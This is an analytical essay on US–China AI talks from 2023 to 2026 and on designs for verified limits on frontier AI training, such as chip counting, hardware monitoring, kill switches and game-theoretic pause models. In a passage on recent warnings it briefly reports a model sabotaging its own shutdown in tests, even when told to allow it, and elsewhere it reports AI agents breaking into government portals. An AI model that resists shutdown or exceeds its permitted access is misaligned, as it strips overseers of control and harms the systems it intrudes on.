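American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2023. They have agreed on some general principles and a channel for reporting incidents, but not on any limits on the systems either country may build. The public record consists of official statements, press reports and the recollections of American participants, so it shows what each government asked for or offered much better than what its leaders believed.

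### Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI and authorised talks in Geneva the following year. Four attendees at those talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

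According to Sullivan, Beijing believed that the extreme risks were remote and that Washington wanted to hold China back. The second belief had some basis, since the United States was asking China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while refusing to sell it the best chips for building such systems. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing held the first belief. He thinks Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and understand the risks. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have called the danger theoretical as a bargaining position, to keep the talks on export controls. Both accounts come from the American side, so they cannot settle which is correct.

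In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). This wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, though press accounts often describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to interpret radar warnings or recommend a launch, as long as a person made the final decision. There is no sign that either leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither had to change his mind to agree. Sullivan valued the statement mainly as "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

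### What Mythos changed

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Officials and people in the industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials from the two countries quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

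This is the best evidence in the record that American beliefs changed. The shift happened under the same president and during the same race with China, so neither a new leader nor a new rivalry can explain it. Officials seem to have concluded that having no contact with Beijing about AI had become dangerous.

But the same model strengthened the case for racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads relations with China, called Mythos a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they thought the winner of the race would take everything.

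In the trust model, these two reactions can cancel out. When Arvia's president came to think a race would be twice as harmful, the trust she needed before holding back fell from 86% to 80%. But if the same news also convinces her that being left behind would mean a loss of 12 instead of 8, the figure rises to 89% (8/9). She is then less willing to hold back than she was at first, even though she fears the race more.

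Beijing's reaction is harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm in both capitals, but the most specific account, from Remler, is about technologists. He said many were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair" and some thought they might never catch up with their American competitors. Technologists who feel this way may want more chips rather than limits.

Trump and Xi agreed at the May summit to create a Board of Trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two governments did not agree to set up a channel for talks on AI until September. Before the May trip, an American official had said the form of any such channel was "yet to be determined".

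### The September agreement

Bessent's public view of the race did not soften. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to work on a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". The session was part of wider consultations on trade (China Daily 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Because the officials discussing AI risks are also bargaining over tariffs, they can easily link the two issues.

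Xi then visited the White House, and on 25 September the American government announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

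The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement used only "AI" and said the two countries could exchange views, prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. Chinese officials also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Washington presented the talks mainly as a way to manage danger, while Beijing also hoped they would help the technology develop.

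The two sides also have not published a list of what they mean by AI risks. A shared vocabulary would be a modest first step. They seem to need one, because at the Geneva meeting the Americans came to discuss loss of control and the Chinese wanted to discuss chips.

The September agreement was a clear change from Washington's position in early 2025. It may also reflect a new belief about accidents. Washington could have agreed without changing its beliefs about the AI race, because a government that intends to win still wants to know if its rival's model has escaped control.

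### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York what he expected from the dialogue. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text released by the Treasury, the two countries would compare good practice in testing advanced models before release, compare ways of keeping human judgment in command, and set up a direct line for serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

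The exchange on testing could become a limited start to technical groundwork. A government can use such tests to find out whether a model it can examine is dangerous, but not whether a rival is training another model elsewhere.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general statement by Xi that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

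Bessent's wording was inconsistent. He spoke of "any military decisions", but also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard, because a satellite photograph of a missile launcher cannot show whether an officer weighed the order to fire or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

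Both militaries also have reasons to keep the rule loose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

There is little evidence of a changed belief in any of this. The 2024 statement had already established human control over nuclear use, and the new, unwritten understanding extends the idea to other weapons. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

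American chip policy supports him. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the National Security Council and the Treasury, which also leads the dialogue on shared risks, directed and wrote the rule. A Chinese official who already suspected a trap in 2024 would have little reason to reconsider, although Washington can reasonably regard the dialogue and the restrictions as separate policies.

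Trade talks resumed almost at once, with a working group on agriculture meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. There seems to have been no similar announcement about the AI dialogue in those days, though officials could have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### Objections to slowing down

Trump and Bessent have stated the American objections openly. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). These statements are compatible if he means rules that cost little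 and that each country writes for itself. Bessent also argues on security grounds that American laboratories must stay at the frontier, because their models are the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Beijing has been less direct. Its public statements favour coordination, and its objections are known mostly from its plans and from American negotiators' recollections. The current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Chinese officials have treated export controls as the real issue. China could also argue that the danger comes largely from American companies, since they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. Scott Kennedy of CSIS says that China sees several races in AI and cares more about spreading the technology through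 its factories and services than about reaching AGI first.

If China is focused on applications, it would give up less than the United States under a limit on the most capable models. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described some Americans' suspicion that this focus could be "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains". Most insiders reject this, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the suspicion is an early form of the fear of breakout, and no existing arrangement could test it.

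A limit on AI could also give one country an advantage, because the United States is ahead. Freezing both countries where they are would preserve the American lead, which Beijing would resent. Letting China catch up before any limit applied would remove the lead Washington is trying to protect. Remler's former colleagues have seen a similar problem in negotiations over world trade and cybersecurity, where China said it was behind and won easier terms, which Washington later regretted.

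### Confidence-building

War on the Rocks treats these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary actions that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of a war neither wants. It argues that people should not judge them as arms control, because they do not restrain development, change the balance of power or include any means of verification or enforcement.

The main precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 it led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, whose work the two governments extended to cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea also helped keep encounters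 between warships from escalating.

Such measures require only that both governments believe an accidental war would be a disaster, and both seem to. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started one between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. The claim is striking and rests on one account, but the mechanism is plausible.

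Each side could also learn about the other through the incident channel. Suppose Arvia thinks there is a 50% chance that Belmar is trustworthy and a 50% chance that Belmar will have a serious AI incident this year. A trustworthy Belmar would report an incident 80% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. A report should raise Arvia's trust from 50% to 80%, while a year without one should lower it only to 40%, because there may have been no incident to report.

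Real reports would be less informative if Belmar sent them only when Arvia was bound to find out anyway. They could also harm the sender. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A government that promptly reported such an incident would reveal what its country's systems could do and how badly it controlled them. Even a telephone line for reporting incidents therefore involves the transparency–security trade-off.

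War on the Rocks acknowledges that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. It also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The Cold War hotline did not lead to arms limits on its own. It was set up in the same year as the Limited Test Ban Treaty but did nothing to resolve the dispute over inspecting underground tests.

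The current steps may be close to the most that the US–China relationship allows. All of them let both countries develop AI as fast as they can, and officials in Washington have defended them on that ground. But the American government went from little interest in talks to a formal dialogue within about six months of seeing one alarming model, so its position today is a poor guide to what it would accept after a serious accident.

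Washington and Beijing are not deadlocked over frontier AI, because neither has publicly proposed a limit for the other to reject. The test ban and INF talks, by contrast, stalled over rival proposals. No negotiation on frontier AI limits exists yet, so a concession on verification could not unblock one. The earlier obstacle is that neither government has decided it wants its own frontier developers to slow down, even if the other country's would do the same.

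## Models and designs for verified limits on frontier AI

If Washington and Beijing decided they wanted a limit on frontier AI, each would have to show the other that it was keeping to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into two tasks. A government has to show that its declared computing is what it claims to be, and that it has no undeclared computing large enough to matter. The second task is harder, because no number of clean inspections can prove that there is no hidden data centre, whereas finding one is enough to prove a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, lists this uneven burden of proof and the trade-off between transparency and security among the main difficulties. Both tasks are feasible only because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which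 few factories can make.

### What a government could offer

The smallest verification concession would be a list of data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. Like a list of missile bases, it would prove nothing until someone checked it, and a rival could use it to choose targets. It would reveal little about the largest sites, which use as much electricity as a city and are already hard to hide, but more about small or military ones.

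A government could also let foreign inspectors count its chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say this could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Comparing the count with manufacturers' records would show how many chips were missing. The count would also show a rival how much computing power the country had, and in China's case it might reveal how companies had obtained American chips despite export controls.

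Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so inspectors also need records of each job the chips ran and a way to test whether those records are true. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion), and each of Belmar's chips performs 500 trillion useful operations a second. A banned run would take about 23,000 chip-days, such as 1,000 chips running for 23 days. If Belmar has 10,000 chips, it has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and if inspectors can account for 93% of that time, the rest is too little for a banned run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%, and any unexplained time would add up from month to month.

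This kind of access exposes a developer's code, data and trained model, which are its most valuable secrets. One safeguard is for inspectors to rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions with a finished model, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables to check this limit, but they would not need access to the code.

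In principle, hardware could verify more than a human inspector could while exposing less information. A chip could keep a tamper-proof log of its work, or a secure processor beside it could compare the contents of its memory with the declared job and report only whether they matched. But the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust the hardware, and each might suspect a hidden flaw in a chip designed in the other's country. Baker and colleagues also warn against devices that can enforce rules as well as check them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

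The last concession would be to open up research. Better methods let developers train a more capable model on the same chips, so a government that monitors only chips will miss part of the progress. Open research would let each side see what the other's declared laboratories were trying, but not what any secret ones were doing. Unlike admitting inspectors, sharing research could not be undone, because the rival would keep any training methods it had learned.

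### Six layers, few of them ready

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own work for confidential analysis | Fullest view of what chips do | Both sides must trust the suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
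| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work done, to compare with declared jobs | Can be added to existing chips | Technical problems remain; probably needs trusted data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and almost ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
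| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Needs no permission | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several imperfect layers can add up to a good chance of detection. If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The three that rely on people and spies would catch it 66% of the time. In practice, some layers would tend to fail together, because a small, loyal team would be hard to expose through either whistleblower programmes or interviews.

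The last three methods in the table could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers also have not built or stress-tested many of the devices. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that government and industry create test sites for this hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre.

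Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This makes an early agreement possible, but it would expose more. A government that wanted a deal next year would have to admit people to places where a sensor might be enough a few years later. The Oxford report argues that research now can reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such research would raise the chance of detection while giving the inspecting side less information it could use in a conflict.

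### The MIRI draft agreement

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards it for as long as safety research needs, potentially for decades.

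The United States and China would lead a coalition through a joint executive council and try to bring in every other country. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to verify. Coalition governments would find existing chips through company records, intelligence, power use and challenge inspections, and track new ones from the factory.

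Such a low limit makes verification harder, because inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites than Baker and colleagues planned for. They designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed for Belmar, 2,000 chips running for two months would do about five times as much computing as the MIRI limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what amount of training is dangerous, and because better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable every year.

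To persuade both governments to sign, the draft gives them equal control of the council and lets each verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues say openly that the United States would give up its lead under their plan. They also accept that the plan would forgo useful AI, cost industry money and risk leaking secrets through inspections. Their case rests on fear of human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of it would be unacceptable, since governments already regulate nuclear plants to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

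Leaders could accept that argument, but it does not explain why they would. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better, and they say the political will does not yet exist. The draft therefore assumes that leaders' beliefs will change. Its more realistic purpose is to give negotiators a text to work from if leaders become alarmed. An appendix sets out stages for building up to the full agreement.

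### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which sets out a plan that would allow much more AI development. The plan, called Plan A, is a year-by-year story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the story, the two governments agree in the late 2020s to declare their computing resources and temporarily stop all new training. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, training later resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable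 as the best human experts and use them to work on safety.

In the essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains why each government signs. Several shocks like Claude Mythos convince US officials that they cannot control AI while the race continues, and that slowing down alone would let China overtake them. The Chinese government shares some of these fears. It also knows that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie is better for it.

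The plan therefore gives a reason for China's decision but largely assumes America's. Alexander says the plan makes the United States wise "by narrative fiat" and requires only its rivals to behave believably. The shocks could plausibly cause the American decision, but Mythos both helped to revive talks and strengthened the case for racing. More shocks could strengthen either reaction, and the plan stipulates which one prevails.

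The United States may refuse a deal because of the same terms that would lead China to sign it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that access to American algorithms and time to catch up are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, he says, Beijing would see it as a way of containing China. Better inspection would not remove this fear of unilateral advantage.

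Plan A is meant to reduce that fear by making progress reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each government could destroy the computing power its rival had added since the deal, for example with built-in kill switches, so neither would keep the new chips if the agreement collapsed. Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

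A kill switch works better for hardware than for knowledge, because destroying chips would not take back the algorithms that American companies had published. The United States could therefore still end up worse off than if it had never signed the agreement. A kill switch is also a far larger concession than an inspection, because it gives a rival the power to damage the host's economy. As both economies came to depend on the new chips, neither government would want to destroy them over a minor violation, so a rival might expect to get away with one.

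Leaders could fail to act even if monitoring works. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in most of the possible failures Plan A itself lists, the instruments detect the problem and the people in charge explain it away. Leaders who had staked their careers on the agreement would have a strong reason to do so.

Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, using sales records and the concentration of chips in giant data centres. If Arvia had a million chips, the other 1.5% would be 15,000, enough to exceed the MIRI limit in less than two days. Plan A can tolerate this because its test is how long a hidden project would need to gain a decisive advantage, which Alexander reports as more than ten years. This test resembles the old American standard of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. But no one has tested the 98.5% figure,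 and if inspectors found only 95% of the chips, the hidden share would be more than three times as large.

According to a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's website, a covert project in the scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success and would not be worth trying. The reader objected that China might gain by cheating even if the project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed America down. But the agreement would slow China's declared projects too. The objection is strongest if Beijing mainly fears American progress and expects little punishment for a hidden project.

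Plan A's verification would stop working if developers no longer needed large numbers of chips. Alexander says agreements that do not rely on trust become impossible once someone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted to restrict publication because open research might help someone find a way to do this sooner. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The plan includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but it still depends on the pause ending before those discoveries make verification unworkable.

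### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rivals would voluntarily maintain such a pause. In the main example, one country is six months ahead, both stop improving their models for up to 36 months, and the follower may secretly resume. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. It needs more than six months because about 81% of its progress initially comes from learning what the leader has already done, and this help fades as it catches up.

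Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips and takes less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. The leading country therefore has less and less time to notice and respond.

Gan gives each country the same payoffs: 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 3.2 for cheating when the rival doesn't respond, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If the probability of this is P, the follower's expected payoff from cheating is P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2. This is no higher than the 2.5 from keeping the pause when P is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

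Monitoring produces evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of catching a cheater within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires mw to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window needs a higher m, which costs more money. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and will not spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

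| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than keep paying. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation would last through month 31.8. After that, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the catch-up time would have to be 13.79 months. It is shorter than that even on the first day, so there would be no agreement.

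A slow response shortens cooperation, much as expensive monitoring does. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a warning, cooperation would last only to month 10.9. Closer rivals also have less time to cooperate. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for a deal at the original cost. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so it would need considerably better terms than Gan's main example. One option is to require both countries to do the same safety research, which in his example makes cooperation valuable enough to last until month 25.5.

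Limiting new chips would help too. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time falls during the pause only because its computing power keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would stay the same. It would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure includes the chips the follower adds while catching up. A concession that let inspectors count and limit new chips could therefore do more for a long pause than closer monitoring of training. Kill switches might have a similar effect if a government used them soon enough, but they would not undo progress a cheater had already made.

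In Gan's model, greater fear of AI does not always make an agreement easier. His basic payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race and a 10% chance under cooperation. In the riskier AI Futures Project scenario he uses for the rest of the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to race if the follower cheats is not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk of a race and makes the threat credible, but cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start but cooperation is worth less, and at the original monitoring cost it lasts only until month 0.1.

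These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though the leader in his simulation still finishes first after a scheduled restart. Every warning in the model is true, so no government restarts the race over a false alarm.

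The most important omission for arms control is the harm inspections can do to a government's security, which Gan says lies outside the model. In the model, monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. By his figures, the agreement cannot start if a unit of monitoring costs more than 47. If exposing secrets to inspectors mattered about three-quarters as much to a government as the money it spent on monitoring, the effect would be the same as raising that cost from 27 to 47. Monitoring hardware that protects secrets could therefore matter as much as hardware that is cheap.

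### How an agreement would end

Leaders may also refuse to sign because they cannot see how a limit would be lifted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training like MIRI's, signed by China and the NATO countries. He assumes that nobody has working kill switches, so a country that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation.

Finke recommends a first term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose tests for deciding when developers could safely build more powerful models. The tests would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on the tests, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. Finke does not let the organisation decide alone, because some governments will fear AI more than others, and governments might therefore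 consider the tests too strict or too loose.

A fixed end date for a limit is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. It also gives companies a reason to prepare for a burst of development when the limit ends. Safety tests would be a better guide to when to end it, but governments could argue indefinitely over whether a system had passed. None of the treaties Finke surveyed listed particular achievements that would end the treaty, so negotiators would have little to copy.

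Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members should have time to respond. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 agreements. He would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically compete, because states have used such clauses in disputed ways, as North Korea did in leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

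All of this assumes that leaders want a limit. Finke assumes they would consider AI a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that prominent AI figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the risks, and that governments willing to negotiate would probably share that view. The assumption is reasonable for designing exit terms, but it is not evidence that governments will become willing to negotiate. That level of fear also did not settle the dispute over inspectors in the test ban talks.

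## Arguments over whether the Cold War pattern transfers to AI

Researchers disagree about how much nuclear arms control can teach about limiting AI. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expressed "qualified optimism", arguing that with enough preparation, most of the foreseeable difficulties in verifying an AI treaty would be ones that nuclear inspectors had already managed. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as something governments can count and cap. The two sides disagree more about some of the six conditions that seemed to help end earlier deadlocks than about others.

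### Fear of the race

Baker lists the degree of perceived risk as a major difference between the nuclear and AI cases. Nuclear negotiators worked after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas some of the dangers of AI are still speculative, and AI has caused no comparable disaster that might persuade a doubtful president. On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fear of AI taking over was "a hoax" and that the United States had to beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

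Hiroshima did not frighten governments into restraint. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came eighteen years later, and the nuclear powers spent most of that time building more bombs. The attack had shown them that the weapon was terrible and that it worked. Baker gives more credit to the Cuban missile crisis, which he says convinced world leaders to do more to prevent a nuclear war. The test ban papers only partly support him, because even before the crisis in October 1962, Kennedy feared having no agreement.

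Beijing may also be more worried than its public position suggests. On the day Trump spoke to Huang, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The body wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that the speed of change might exceed human control. Standards officials do not speak for Xi Jinping, but the passage is some evidence against the American impression from the 2024 Geneva talks that Chinese officials thought the danger was academic.

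The new US–China dialogue could bring such worries into the open. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that officials tell each other how they assess and handle particular risks, instead of negotiating. Officials who aren't bargaining have less reason to hide their fears. They may still hesitate, because the other side could use what they admit in a later negotiation.

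### Restraint or racing after a warning

An event might settle disagreements about AI's dangers that argument cannot. Baker and colleagues think a terrorist attack that used AI, a near-miss or a clear experimental result could create a consensus that AI is a danger comparable to nuclear war, a view that is now disputed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

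Baker's best historical example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had come close to secretly building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to those IAEA inspectors were visiting. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked the sites a state declared. After the discovery, the agency began using existing powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, and dozens of states agreed to new rules that made it easier to look for undeclared sites. The scare clearly led to stronger inspection, but Iraq had just lost a war, and the new rules mainly bound states that had already promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would require Washington and Beijing to accept restraint on a technology in which both are trying to lead.

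The warnings of 2025 and 2026 have had mixed effects. Dodge and Hochberg describe several. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws. A Chinese state-sponsored group used another Anthropic product to attack about 30 organisations and got into roughly four, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. In a contrived test, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 runs out of 100, and in 7 out of 100 when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg accept that such behaviour makes it very important to control the spread of the technology, but conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can and deny the technology to China.

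By contrast, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, IFP reports. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models. He proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and more international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

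In the same essay, Amodei asked for tighter curbs on Chinese developers to keep the United States ahead. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, another state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook". These newspapers had their own reasons for hostility, but the call was weak evidence of sincerity because a company that only wanted to hold back Chinese competitors could have made the same proposal. Chinese AI experts were still rejecting a slowdown in early December, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

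Eleven days after Trump spoke of a hoax, his government announced the dialogue with China. Amodei's essay can't have contributed much to that, because officials had already planned the talks. By November Trump was calling the technology "almost completely good" but adding that "we have to watch it". So far, warnings have made governments readier to talk about incidents but no readier to accept limits. None of these events was a disaster on the scale Liao has in mind, so they don't show what effect one would have.

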